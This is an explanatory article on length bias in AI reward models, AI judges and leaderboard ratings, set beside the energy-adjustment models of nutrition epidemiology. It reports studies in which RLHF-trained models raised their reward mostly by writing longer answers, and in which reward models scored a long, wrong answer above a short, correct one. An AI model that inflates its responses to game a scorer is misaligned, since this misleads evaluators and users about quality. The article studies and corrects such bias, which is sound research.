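# Adjusting AI Reward and Evaluation Scores for Response Length with Energy-Adjustment Models from Epidemiology

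## Why longer answers score higher and how nutrition research met a similar problem

Length bias is the tendency of a scoring method to give longer responses higher scores than their content merits. Developers compare AI language models by scoring their responses, and human voters, AI judges and neural networks built for scoring have all tended to score longer responses higher. A model can therefore rise in a ranking by writing more. Evaluators try to correct for this in several ways, but two corrections can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

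Nutrition researchers face a similar problem when they study one nutrient, because people who eat more of it usually eat more of everything. They have argued since the 1980s about how to handle this. Here, a score is any number that an evaluator assigns to a response or a model. Length is the number of characters or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in the visible answer, excluding any hidden reasoning.

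### Four kinds of score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single value. They then train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. Roitman (2026) warns in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that the raw outputs can have any scale and offset. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compare two answers to the question of why leaves change colour, a short correct one and a long, well-formatted one that was wrong and included an invented "autumn hormone". A reward model named FsfairX scored the wrong answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one.

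An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare two responses. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks that model's response over an opponent's. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. Shinoda and colleagues report a win rate of 32.06% on this benchmark for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

Ratings from human votes come from websites where visitors see two responses side by side and choose one. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, runs the best-known leaderboard of this sort, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another. Both convert votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

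$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

Each competitor $i$ has a strength, $r_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is $e^{r_i} / (e^{r_i} + e^{r_j})$. This chance depends only on the difference between the two strengths, so adding 10 to every strength changes nothing. Equal strengths give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

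Developers use the same formula to train reward models, comparing individual responses instead of whole models. Under this formula, FsfairX's lead of 0.0156 for the wrong answer about leaves means a 50.4% chance that a rater would choose it. Roitman lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only differences in that number matter, and each comparison is independent of the others. Real votes often violate these assumptions. If voters prefer longer answers, the plain formula also includes that preference in its estimate of strength, because it has no other term to account for it.

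Rubric points are the fourth kind of score. A person or an AI judge marks each response against written criteria. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth), each marked from 1 to 5. The marks would add up to between 5 and 25, though the judge stated its overall verdict separately. Completeness and reasoning depth are hard to show in few words, so such a rubric can favour longer answers even when the judge applies it correctly.

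### How closely scores follow length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a language model's apparent improvement from reinforcement learning from human feedback came from longer responses. In this stage of training, developers adjust a model so that a reward model scores its responses higher. They used three preference datasets: WebGPT, with 19,600 human-labelled examples of long answers to open questions; Stack, with 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with 40,000 machine-labelled dialogue preferences. For each dataset, they trained a reward model, trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model to maximise the reward model's score, and compared the Llama model's responses before and after that training.

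| Result in Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the label favours the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length with reward, among responses to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length in tokens, before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
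| Win rate over the starting model after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores closely tracked length. Removing the imbalance from the data did not reliably fix this. On WebGPT, it lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

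For the fourth row of the table, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide, measured the increase in reward within each bucket, and averaged these increases, giving more weight to buckets with more responses. Reward on WebGPT rose by 0.82 overall and by 0.02 within buckets, about 2% of the total gain. That share should be read with caution, because WebGPT responses from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few buckets contained many of both. In a second training run, which kept the model closer to its starting point and so produced more overlap, the share was 15.1%. In both runs, most of the gain on WebGPT accompanied the shift to longer answers.

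The last row comes from an experiment that dropped the reward model and rewarded responses for approaching a target length. This did about as well as ordinary training. Simulated annotators running on OpenAI models produced the win rates, and Singhal and colleagues caution that these annotators may themselves favour length. Training on length evidently changed more than the length of the responses. When the researchers sampled eight responses from the untrained model and kept the longest, those responses were longer than the length-trained model's, but their win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

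Later work found the effect again, but not always in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct solutions that averaged 171 words in their concise form and 477 in their verbose form. All five models showed a statistically significant length effect. The oldest, which uses the DeBERTa architecture, favored verbose correct solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, scored verbose correct solutions lower and could rank a concise wrong solution above a correct one.

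AI judges divide in much the same way. Soumik tested five judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, on 50 pairs in which one response was an expansion of the other to roughly 2.8 times the length, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a difference of six verdicts, which is weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers shorter responses. On another 25 pairs, the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer, and every judge picked the complete one at least 88% of the time.

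The public evidence for human voters is less direct. Arena reported in August 2024 that its ranking changed once it controlled for length and markdown formatting, but it added both controls together, so the change can't be attributed to length alone. In *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026), training on an uncorrected learned reward made responses 35.2% shorter. An evaluator adjusting for length therefore has to measure the size and sign of its effect for the particular scorer in use.

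### The same difficulty with diets

Comparing people who eat a lot of sugar with people who eat little is a misleading way to test whether sugar raises blood glucose. As Tomova, Arnold and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research*, people who eat more of any one component of the diet typically eat more food overall, and they often differ in body size and composition. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of sugar with the effects of eating more fat, protein and everything else. In a Korean study, *Association between Total Sugar Intake and Metabolic Syndrome*, people who got more than 20% of their energy from sugar also consumed more of every macronutrient.

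Failing to separate a nutrient from total energy intake can change a study's conclusion. In *Dietary Fructose Intake, Metabolic Profile, and Liver Disease-Related Quality of Life*, adults with larger waists reported eating more fructose (correlation 0.26), but the association shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for total energy. Willett, Howe and Kushi (1997), in *Adjustment for total energy intake in epidemiologic studies*, warned that ignoring total energy can hide an association or even reverse it. Nutrition researchers mainly use four models to adjust for it: they add total energy to the regression alongside the nutrient, use only the part of nutrient intake that total energy does not predict, divide the nutrient by total energy, or split total energy into parts.

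Response length resembles total energy intake because it tends to increase with almost everything else a response contains. The analogy is imperfect because sugar is part of total energy, while the identity of the model that wrote a response is not part of the response's length.

### Estimand, confounder, mediator and collider

Choosing among adjustments takes four terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

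An *estimand* is the quantity an analysis aims to estimate, and the analyst should state it before choosing a method. Evaluators comparing models can easily confuse two estimands. The raw gap is the difference between two models' mean scores, including any effect of length. The equal-length gap is what that difference would be if both models' responses had the same length.

A *confounder* is a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The prompt is a confounder when we estimate how length affects scores. A request for an essay produces a longer response than a request for a date, and the essay may also score higher for reasons unrelated to length.

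A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. If model A writes longer answers than model B and the judge rewards length, then part of the effect of choosing A comes through length. Shinoda and colleagues apply this idea to reward models. They locate the neurons whose activity tracks length and four other features of style, treat that activity as a mediator, and ask what the rewards would be if two responses were equivalent in these features. The total effect includes the effect of changes in the mediator, just as the raw gap includes the effect of differences in length. The equal-length gap is a kind of controlled direct effect, which is the effect that remains when the mediator is held at one value.

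A *collider* is a variable that two others both affect, and holding it fixed makes those two depend on each other. Necessary content and padding both add to a response's length, so among responses of exactly 300 words, those with more necessary content have less padding. Tomova and colleagues describe total energy in the same way, because at a fixed number of calories, eating more sugar means eating less of something else.

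Evaluators do not always distinguish confounders from mediators. Arena describes length as a confounder in its comparison of models, while conceding that the definition "is to some extent up to our interpretation". Strictly, length is not a confounder, because a response's length cannot affect which model wrote it. Length comes after the choice of model, as a mediator does. Adjusting for a confounder corrects the estimate of the raw gap between models, whereas holding a mediator fixed estimates a different quantity. Nutrition researchers face a similar choice. According to *Tolerable upper intake level for dietary sugars*, a review of the evidence on sugars, the right model depends on whether energy intake is a confounder or a mediator of the relationship under study.

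### One bias, several corrections

Roitman's June 2026 guide offers practitioners three corrections for length bias: divide the reward by the response's length, include length as a feature in training so that the reward model learns to ignore it, or remove the effect of length afterwards by regression. These correspond loosely to three of the four nutrition models. The guide presents all three as remedies for a single bias and does not mention that they can be used to answer different questions.

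In a hypothetical example, model A averages 8 points with 400-token responses, model B averages 6 points with 200-token responses, and each extra 100 tokens adds half a point for either model. Subtracting the effect of length leaves A ahead by one point. Dividing by length puts B ahead, with 3 points per 100 tokens to A's 2. Both calculations are correct, but subtraction estimates the gap at equal length, while division compares points per token.

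Nutrition researchers have often overlooked the same difference. In *Meta-analyses of dietary exposures must consider energy adjustment*, Ortega, Tennant and colleagues (2025) examined 144 statistical models from 82 studies of saturated fat or fish and heart disease. They classified 119 of the models as estimating a substitution effect, the effect of eating more of one thing and equally less of others. The original researchers recognised this in only 16 cases. The researchers who pooled the studies in eight meta-analyses never acknowledged that they might be averaging different effects.

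As of December 2026, one search of a preprint server and one of the open web found no published work that applies the nutrition models to AI scores by name. These searches could have missed a paper, especially one that uses the same algebra under other names. For now, any claim that applies a nutrition model to AI scores needs its own derivation, because the nutrition literature is evidence only about diets and the evidence about AI scores comes from separate work on reward models and judges.

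## Four ways to adjust for energy intake and the effect each one estimates

The four nutrition models grew out of an argument that began in 1986, when Walter Willett and Meir Stampfer of Harvard published a commentary in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*. They urged researchers to analyse what people eat in relation to how much they eat. *Total Energy Intake* (2023), a retrospective in the same journal, reported that the commentary had been cited more than 2,886 times and that most studies of diet and disease now adjust for energy in some form. Between 1986 and 1997, epidemiologists and statisticians worked out that three of the models are rearrangements of one equation. The choice of arrangement determines which effect appears as the coefficient for sugar.

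### Willett's case for holding energy fixed

Willett's case begins with physiology. Body size, physical activity and metabolic efficiency largely determine how much energy a person needs, and someone whose weight is stable eats about as much energy as they use. The link with body size is strong. Ravussin (1986), which Willett later cited, measured the energy use of 177 people over 24 hours in a respiratory chamber, a sealed room in which researchers calculate energy use from the gases a person breathes. Differences in fat-free mass explained 81% of the variance in energy use between people, but considerable variation remained after allowing for fat-free mass.

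If this is right, total energy can confound a study of one nutrient. An active person eats more sugar, fat and fibre than an inactive person of the same size, and activity also protects the heart. Sugar could appear to prevent heart disease in a study that ignored total energy. Total energy is a proxy for size, activity and metabolism, which are hard to measure directly. Adjusting for it removes some of the confounding caused by these differences between people who eat more and people who eat less.

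The physiology also affects which dietary advice is useful. In *Dietary assessment methods*, a letter to the *British Journal of Nutrition*, Willett (1995) argued that people can't usually change their total energy intake much over the long term unless their weight or activity changes a great deal. Most changes in diet must therefore be changes in composition. Someone who gives up sugar will eat something else, so the practical question is what to eat within a roughly fixed total.

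This question is about the substitution effect, which is the effect of eating more sugar while cutting the same amount of energy from other food. The addition effect is the effect of eating more sugar while the rest of the diet stays the same, so that total energy rises. Willett prefers the substitution effect, and even critics of his methods accept that preference. In *Reply to WC Willett et al*, Tomova, Arnold and colleagues (2022) agreed that most nutrition research will concern comparisons at equal energy.

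The fixed-energy argument is weaker for things people consume on top of their meals, since a sugary drink may not displace an equal amount of other food. Ortega and colleagues suggest that the addition effect may be of more interest for sweetened drinks and snacks, and the substitution effect for core foods such as meat or vegetables. The argument is also much weaker when the outcome is body weight, because extra energy is one of the main ways sugar could affect weight.

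### The partition and covariate models

Geoffrey Howe, Anthony Miller and Meera Jain responded to the commentary with a letter in 1986. Howe favoured the partition model. Let $S$ be energy from sugar, $R$ energy from all other food and $T = S + R$ total energy, each in hundreds of kilocalories, and let $Y$ be blood glucose in mg/dL. The partition model is

$$Y = b_0 + b_1 S + b_2 R$$

Here $b_1$ is the addition effect of sugar, the change in glucose when sugar rises by 100 kcal and other food stays the same. Tomova and colleagues give an example with invented values, in which $b_1$ is 5 and $b_2$, the average effect of other food, is 3.

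The covariate model, which nutrition researchers call the standard model, puts sugar next to total energy instead:

$$Y = c_0 + c_1 S + c_2 T$$

Since $R = T - S$, the partition model turns into the covariate model by substitution:

$$Y = b_0 + b_1 S + b_2 (T - S) = b_0 + (b_1 - b_2) S + b_2 T$$

The covariate model's coefficient for sugar is therefore $5 - 3 = 2$, and its coefficient for total energy is 3. The sugar coefficient has fallen from 5 to 2, although the data are the same and the model fits them equally well. The new sugar coefficient is the substitution effect. When total energy is held fixed, eating 100 kcal more sugar means eating 100 kcal less of other food, so the added sugar raises glucose by 5 and the reduction in other food lowers it by 3.

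The two equations make the same prediction for everybody. Someone who eats 400 kcal of sugar and 1,600 kcal of other food has $S = 4$, $R = 16$ and $T = 20$. Leaving out the constant, the partition model gives $5 \times 4 + 3 \times 16 = 68$ and the covariate model gives $2 \times 4 + 3 \times 20 = 68$. If this person swaps 100 kcal of other food for sugar, both models give 70. If they add 100 kcal of sugar and change nothing else, both give 73.

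The coefficient of 3 for total energy is the addition effect of other food, not the effect of energy in general. With sugar held fixed, total energy can rise only if the person eats more of something else.

In a 1989 letter, Malcolm Pike, Leslie Bernstein and Ruth Peters set out how the methods convert into one another. Palmgren (1993), in *Controlling for total energy intake in regression models for assessing macronutrient effects*, reports that they showed the choice between the methods to be a matter of taste. The choice does not affect the predictions, but it does change what the sugar coefficient estimates, so a reader who sees a 5 in one paper and a 2 in another may mistake them for conflicting estimates of the same effect.

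Palmgren accepted the conversions but doubted the assumption behind all the methods, that outside influences on eating affect every source of energy uniformly. An active person might get most of their extra energy from starch, for example, which would make total energy a poor stand-in for activity in a study of fat. Palmgren also objected that if nutrients have separate and perhaps opposite effects, the adjusted effect of any one of them is relative to the effects of the others. In the example, the 2 for sugar would become 7 if other food lowered glucose by 2 instead of raising it by 3, even though sugar's own effect would be unchanged.

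The "other food" in a substitution effect is whatever mixture the people in the study happen to eat. To make the comparison more specific, a researcher can split it up. Let $P$ be energy from protein and $Q$ the energy from everything except sugar and protein:

$$Y = b_0 + b_1 S + b_P P + b_Q Q$$

Replacing $P$ with $T - S - Q$ gives sugar a coefficient of $b_1 - b_P$, the effect of eating sugar instead of protein. Nutrition researchers call the resulting model the leave-one-out model, because it includes total energy and every source except the one that sugar replaces. In simulated data, Tomova, Gilthorpe and Tennant (2022), in *Theory and performance of substitution models for estimating relative causal effects*, got an estimate of 3.20 for sugar in place of protein, both with a leave-one-out model and by subtracting partition coefficients. For sugar in place of the average of everything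 else, the covariate model and the two-part partition model both gave 2.05.

All this algebra requires the parts to add up to the total. A model with fish in grams and total energy in kilocalories doesn't meet this condition, so its fish coefficient is neither a clean addition effect nor a clean substitution effect. This mistake is common. Of the 119 substitution models that Ortega and colleagues identified, 99 contained dietary variables in different units.

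### The residual model

Willett and Stampfer's preferred method takes two steps. The researcher first regresses sugar on total energy across all the people in the study and keeps each person's residual, which is the sugar they eat beyond what their total energy predicts:

$$S' = S - (x_0 + x_1 T)$$

Suppose $x_0$ is 0 and $x_1$ is 0.2, so people get an average of 20 kcal of every extra 100 from sugar. We would expect someone who eats 2,000 kcal a day to get 400 kcal from sugar. If they actually get 450, their residual is 50 kcal. *Learn More about Energy Adjustment*, a primer from the US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, describes the residual as uncorrelated with total energy and directly related to the choice and composition of food.

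In the second step, the researcher regresses glucose on the residual:

$$Y = e_0 + e_1 S'$$

In ordinary least squares, the usual method of fitting a straight-line model, $e_1$ is always equal to the covariate model's $c_1$. The slope in a regression on one variable is the covariance of that variable with the outcome, divided by the variable's variance:

$$e_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, S')}{\mathrm{Var}(S')}$$

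The fitted covariate model splits $Y$ into $c_0 + c_1 S + c_2 T$ and an error. Least squares makes the error uncorrelated with $S$ and $T$, and therefore with $S'$, which is a linear combination of them. Least squares also makes $S'$ uncorrelated with $T$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(Y, S')$ reduces to $c_1 \mathrm{Cov}(S, S')$. Because $S$ is $S'$ plus a linear function of $T$, this equals $c_1 \mathrm{Var}(S')$. Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(S')$ gives $c_1$, which is 2 in the example.

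The residual model thus estimates the same substitution effect as the covariate model, and any bias in one is also in the other. But if the second step leaves out total energy, the variation in glucose that total energy explains goes into the error term, and the software reports a larger standard error.

The equality also depends on the second step having no other variables. If the researcher adds age there but leaves out total energy, the residual and total energy may be correlated among people of the same age, and the sugar coefficient can then include some of the effect of total energy. Keeping total energy in the second step prevents this. Stubbendorff, Hallström and colleagues (2025), in *Greenhouse gas emissions in relation to micronutrient intake and implications of energy*, tried several adjustments on data from 25,970 people in Malmö, with age and season in every model. The covariate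 model and the residual model with total energy in its second step gave identical estimates.

Epidemiologists use logistic regression when the outcome is whether someone gets a disease, and it brings a different problem. It describes effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of getting the disease divided by the chance of not getting it. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one with low total energy intake and one with high, and half the people in each group have a high sugar residual and half have a low one.

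| | Risk with low sugar residual | Risk with high sugar residual | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low total energy | 20% | 50% | 4.0 |
| High total energy | 50% | 80% | 4.0 |
| Both groups together | 35% | 65% | 3.4 |

Sugar multiplies the odds by 4 in each group, and the residual is unrelated to total energy, but a logistic regression that leaves out total energy gives an odds ratio of 3.4. The difference in risk stays at 30 percentage points in every row. The odds ratio shrinks because averaging risks and then converting the result to odds is not the same as averaging odds. Willett and colleagues cite a 1984 paper by Mitchell Gail on this kind of bias. The shrinkage is small when the disease is rare in every group, as it is in many cohort studies. It disappears if total energy stays in the second step, because the residual model is then an exact rearrangement of the covariate model, even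 in logistic regression.

### The ratio model

The ratio model, which nutrition researchers call the nutrient density model, divides sugar by total energy. Some versions also include total energy as a separate term:

$$Y = d_0 + d_1 \frac{S}{T} \quad \text{or} \quad Y = d_0 + d_1 \frac{S}{T} + d_2 T$$

With total energy in the model, $d_1$ is a substitution effect per percentage point of energy. For someone who eats 2,000 kcal, raising sugar's share by one percentage point means swapping 20 kcal of other food for sugar. If a swap of 100 kcal raises glucose by 2 mg/dL, a swap of 20 kcal raises it by 0.4. For someone who eats 3,000 kcal, one percentage point is 30 kcal and the rise would be 0.6. The ratio model has a single $d_1$ for everyone, so it can't reproduce both figures. It fits exactly only if a swap of 100 kcal has a smaller effect in people who eat more, which could be true of some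 nutrients but is a different assumption from the covariate model's.

Without a term for total energy, the ratio model predicts the same glucose for two people with the same share of sugar, however much they eat. If the person who eats 2,000 kcal doubled everything in their diet, sugar's share would stay at 20%, but food's contribution to glucose in the partition model would rise from 68 to 136. Eating more of any other food lowers sugar's share, so if $d_1$ is positive, the ratio model predicts that other food lowers glucose. In the example, other food raises glucose by 3 per 100 kcal.

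Willett and Stampfer described this difficulty in 1986, warning that dividing by a variable does not necessarily control for it and that a nutrient's density will tend to be associated with disease in the opposite direction to total energy (quoted in Tomova and colleagues' reply to Willett). Stubbendorff and colleagues found a reversal of this sort in the Malmö data. People whose diets caused more greenhouse gas emissions per day had higher intakes of all 17 micronutrients examined, but higher emissions per 1,000 kcal generally went with lower daily intakes. When the model also included total energy, the results for emissions per 1,000 kcal largely agreed with those for emissions per day.

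### Four effects from three models

Kipnis, Freedman and colleagues (1993), in *Interpretation of energy adjustment models for nutritional epidemiology*, showed that energy-adjustment models address four effects: adding the nutrient, substituting it for other nutrients, adding other nutrients, and adding the nutrient and other nutrients together in a specific ratio. A researcher can estimate any of the four effects from any of three models.

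The example with coefficients of 5 and 3 shows how this works. The residual model needs total energy in its second step for the purpose:

$$Y = e_0 + e_1 S' + e_2 T$$

In this version, $e_2$ is the effect of eating 100 kcal more in total while the residual stays the same. The residual stays the same only if sugar rises at its usual rate of 20 kcal per 100 kcal of total energy, so $e_2 = 0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.4$. This is an effect of the fourth kind, adding sugar and other food in a set ratio.

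| Change in the diet | Partition: $5S + 3R$ | Covariate: $2S + 3T$ | Residual with total: $2S' + 3.4T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 kcal of sugar | 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0.8 × 2 + 3.4 = 5 |
| Swap 100 kcal of other food for sugar | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Add 100 kcal of other food | 3 | 3 | 3.4 − 0.2 × 2 = 3 |
| Add 20 kcal of sugar and 80 kcal of other food | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 | 0.2 × 2 + 3 = 3.4 | 3.4 |

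Every row gives the same answer in all three columns, so a researcher can get either effect from either the covariate model or the partition model. For example, adding the two coefficients in the covariate model gives the addition effect, and subtracting in the partition model gives the substitution effect. But most readers look only at the sugar coefficient, and the effect it estimates depends on the model.

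The conversion does require some extra work to find out how precise the result is. Software prints a standard error for each coefficient in the model it has fitted, but the precision of a difference also depends on how the errors of the two coefficients move together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(b_1 - b_2) = \mathrm{Var}(b_1) + \mathrm{Var}(b_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(b_1, b_2)$$

Kipnis and colleagues also worked out the relative standard errors of the four effects. In practice, the simplest approach is to fit the model in which the effect of interest has its own coefficient.

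### What happens when intake is cut into categories

The conversions work because sugar, other food and total energy enter the equations as quantities that add up. Epidemiologists often sort people into quarters by intake instead and compare the top quarter with the bottom. In the meta-analyses that Ortega and colleagues reviewed, 74 of the 104 versions of saturated fat or fish intake in the original studies were categories of this kind.

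*Energy adjustment methods for nutritional epidemiology* (Brown, Kipnis and colleagues, 1994) used theory and computer simulations to examine how sorting people into quarters affects the models. After sorting, the residual, covariate and partition models were no longer equivalent. The residual model detected trends across the quarters better than the covariate model and gave more meaningful odds ratios. It also had less leftover confounding when researchers divided the adjusting variable into categories too. The residual model's results were very close to those of the ratio model.

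Two hypothetical people show why the order of the steps matters. Anna eats 1,600 kcal a day, including 400 from sugar, and Ben eats 3,000 kcal, including 450 from sugar. Ben eats more sugar, so he ranks higher by absolute intake. But at the usual rate of 20 kcal of sugar per 100 kcal of energy, we would expect Anna to eat 320 kcal of sugar and Ben 600. Anna's residual is therefore +80 and Ben's is −150, so she ranks far above him by residual. The ratio model gives the same order, since sugar is 25% of Anna's energy and 15% of Ben's.

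Sorting by absolute intake puts people who eat a lot of everything in the top quarter. Few people in the top quarter then have the same total energy as people in the bottom quarter, so the regression has little to compare. Sorting by residual produces quarters that are similar in total energy, so a crude adjustment for the total distorts the estimate less. These results give the residual model a practical advantage that doesn't appear in the algebra for continuous intakes. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the finding about statistical power holds on the condition that the true intakes and the relationships between them are known without error.

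Dividing total energy itself into categories does not hold it constant, because people in the same category still differ in how much they eat. Someone can therefore eat more sugar without eating equally less of other food. Ortega and colleagues found that nine of the 111 models that included total energy as a covariate used categories. They describe the resulting estimates as an uninterpretable mixture of addition and substitution.

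### Effects that no regression can separate

Researchers often want to know something that none of the four effects expresses directly: whether sugar does harm because it is sugar or because it is energy. Epidemiologists call the first a specific effect and the second a generic effect. It seems natural to put both in one equation, where $g$ is the generic effect of energy and $h_S$ and $h_R$ are the specific effects of sugar and other food:

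$$Y = a + gT + h_S S + h_R R$$

Wacholder, Schatzkin and colleagues (1994), in *Can energy adjustment separate the effects of energy from those of specific*, macronutrients, showed that such a model is not identifiable, which means that different values of its coefficients fit the data equally well and the data can't decide between them. The reason is that $T = S + R$ for every person. Adding any number to $g$ and subtracting the same number from both $h_S$ and $h_R$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The example with coefficients of 5 and 3 is compatible with all of these accounts:

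| Account | Generic effect of energy | Specific effect of sugar | Specific effect of other food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy as such does nothing | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| All energy raises glucose, and sugar raises it further | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All energy raises glucose, and other food partly offsets this | 5 | 0 | −2 |

In each row, 100 kcal more sugar raises glucose by 5 in total, and 100 kcal more of other food raises it by 3. A larger study wouldn't help, because total energy would still equal the sum of its sources for every additional person. A feeding experiment wouldn't help either, because nobody can eat more energy without eating more of some source of it.

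The usual models produce estimates only because each omits a variable. The covariate model omits other food, which amounts to setting its specific effect to zero, as in the second row. The partition model omits total energy, as in the first row. Wacholder and colleagues warned that interpreting a coefficient from these models as a specific or generic effect requires further assumptions, which they called almost always questionable.

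In their example, a hypothetical study finds that breast cancer risk rises with fat intake but not with protein or carbohydrate intake. This could mean that fat has a specific effect and that energy and the other macronutrients have none. It could also mean that all energy raises the risk, and that protein and carbohydrate each have a specific protective effect that cancels it. A biologist may find the second explanation far-fetched, but the regression can't rule it out.

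Wacholder and colleagues added that some useful inferences about causes remain possible. For example, the difference between two specific effects can still be estimated, because adding the same number to both doesn't change it. Sugar's specific effect exceeds that of other food by 2 in every row of the table, which is again the substitution effect. The addition effects of 5 and 3 can also be estimated, as long as nobody divides them into a generic and a specific share.

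Tomova and colleagues later treated total energy and its parts as the same variable at different levels of aggregation. Once their causal diagram includes all the parts, it has no arrow from total energy to glucose. On this view, a generic effect is only a name for what the parts have in common. Wacholder and colleagues thought a generic effect might exist but that the data can't isolate it. Both positions imply that a regression shouldn't be used to estimate the generic effect.

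### The exchange of 1997

In 1997 Howe, who had argued for the partition model in 1986, wrote a review with Willett and Lawrence Kushi that became a standard reference on energy adjustment. They gave three reasons for adjusting. First, it controls confounding by total energy. Second, it predicts what a change in diet would do, because people mostly change the composition of their diets. Third, it removes differences in nutrient intake that come only from differences in total energy and are unrelated to the disease. Those differences would otherwise weaken a real association. The methods they described included regression adjustment of the nutrient and the ratio model with total energy added as a separate term.

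Straight after the review, the journal printed a comment by Freedman and the five colleagues who had written the 1993 and 1994 papers with him. By then the two sides disagreed less than the number of replies suggests. Willett's side had a reason to prefer the substitution effect, and the 1993 algebra doesn't contradict it, since all three interchangeable models can estimate a substitution effect. The identifiability result does rule out a stronger reading of the adjusted coefficient, as the effect of a nutrient with the effect of energy removed.

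Both sides also had to deal with people misreporting their diets. According to the Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, energy adjustment helps because people tend to misreport most foods in the same direction and to a similar degree, although they seem to under-report unhealthy foods more. Someone who reports only 80% of every food they eat still reports the right share of sugar. Willett's 1995 letter prompted Sheila Bingham, Martyn Plummer and Nicholas Day, whose reply appeared alongside it, to check this. They divided nutrient intakes by energy and compared a food questionnaire with weighed records of what people ate. After this adjustment, the correlation between the two rose from 0.43 to 0.66 for protein but hardly changed for calcium, going from 0.51 to 0.49.

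Adjustment does not remove the error, however. In *Effect of measurement error on energy adjustment models*, Kipnis, Freedman and colleagues (1997) found that error in reported intakes shrinks the estimated effects, and that in most cases this sharply reduces a study's power to detect them. They recommended validating the questionnaires against better measurements and correcting the estimates where possible.

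## Whether any of the four models is unbiased in nutrition research

Algebra shows which effect each coefficient represents, but not whether the estimate is accurate. A method is biased if its estimates, averaged over many repetitions of a study, differ from the true value. Nobody knows the true effect of sugar in a real population, so Tomova and colleagues simulated populations with an effect they had set, and checked which models recovered it. Each of the four models missed the true effect in at least one test. A fifth, the all-components model, which gives every source of energy its own coefficient, was accurate in all of them.

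### The simulated diets

The simulation follows a causal diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects. Seven sources of energy (sugars, other carbohydrates, fibre, saturated fat, unsaturated fat, protein and alcohol) each have arrows to blood glucose and total energy. Total energy is therefore a collider, and an unusual one, because its causes determine it completely. Unobserved common causes of what people eat, such as body size, also have arrows to all seven sources.

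Tomova and colleagues based the average intakes and their spread on the UK's National Diet and Nutrition Survey. For each scenario, they simulated 100,000 studies of 1,000 people each. They set sugar's addition effect at an invented 5.0 mg/dL per 100 kcal and its substitution effect at 2.0, which implies an average effect of 3.0 for the other six nutrients.

In one scenario, the seven intakes were unrelated to one another. In the other, a single common cause affected all seven, so people who ate more sugar also tended to eat more or less of other things. The common cause had no direct effect on glucose and could confound the results only through the rest of the diet. The table gives the median estimate from each set of 100,000 studies.

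| Model | Effect it targets | True value | No common cause | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Addition | 5.00 | 5.00 | 8.22 |
| Partition | Addition | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.49 |
| Covariate and residual | Substitution | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| Ratio alone | Substitution, per 1% of energy | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Ratio with total energy | Substitution, per 1% of energy | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
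| All-components | Addition | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| All-components | Substitution | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A regression on sugar alone estimates the addition effect correctly when sugar and the other nutrients have no common cause, because sugar intake is then unrelated to the rest of the diet. If they share a cause, the estimate also includes the effects of other nutrients that rise with sugar, and it increases to 8.22.

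The partition model removes most, but not all, of this error. Suppose that larger people eat more sugar and more starch, but only slightly more fat. Among people who get the same energy from everything except sugar, those who eat more sugar are probably larger, so more of their other food is starch and less is fat. If starch raises glucose more than fat does, the model's estimate of sugar's effect includes that difference, because the model adjusts for the amount of other food but not for which nutrients it contains. The model would be accurate if all the other nutrients had the same effect on glucose as each other, but then researchers would have little reason to study nutrients separately.

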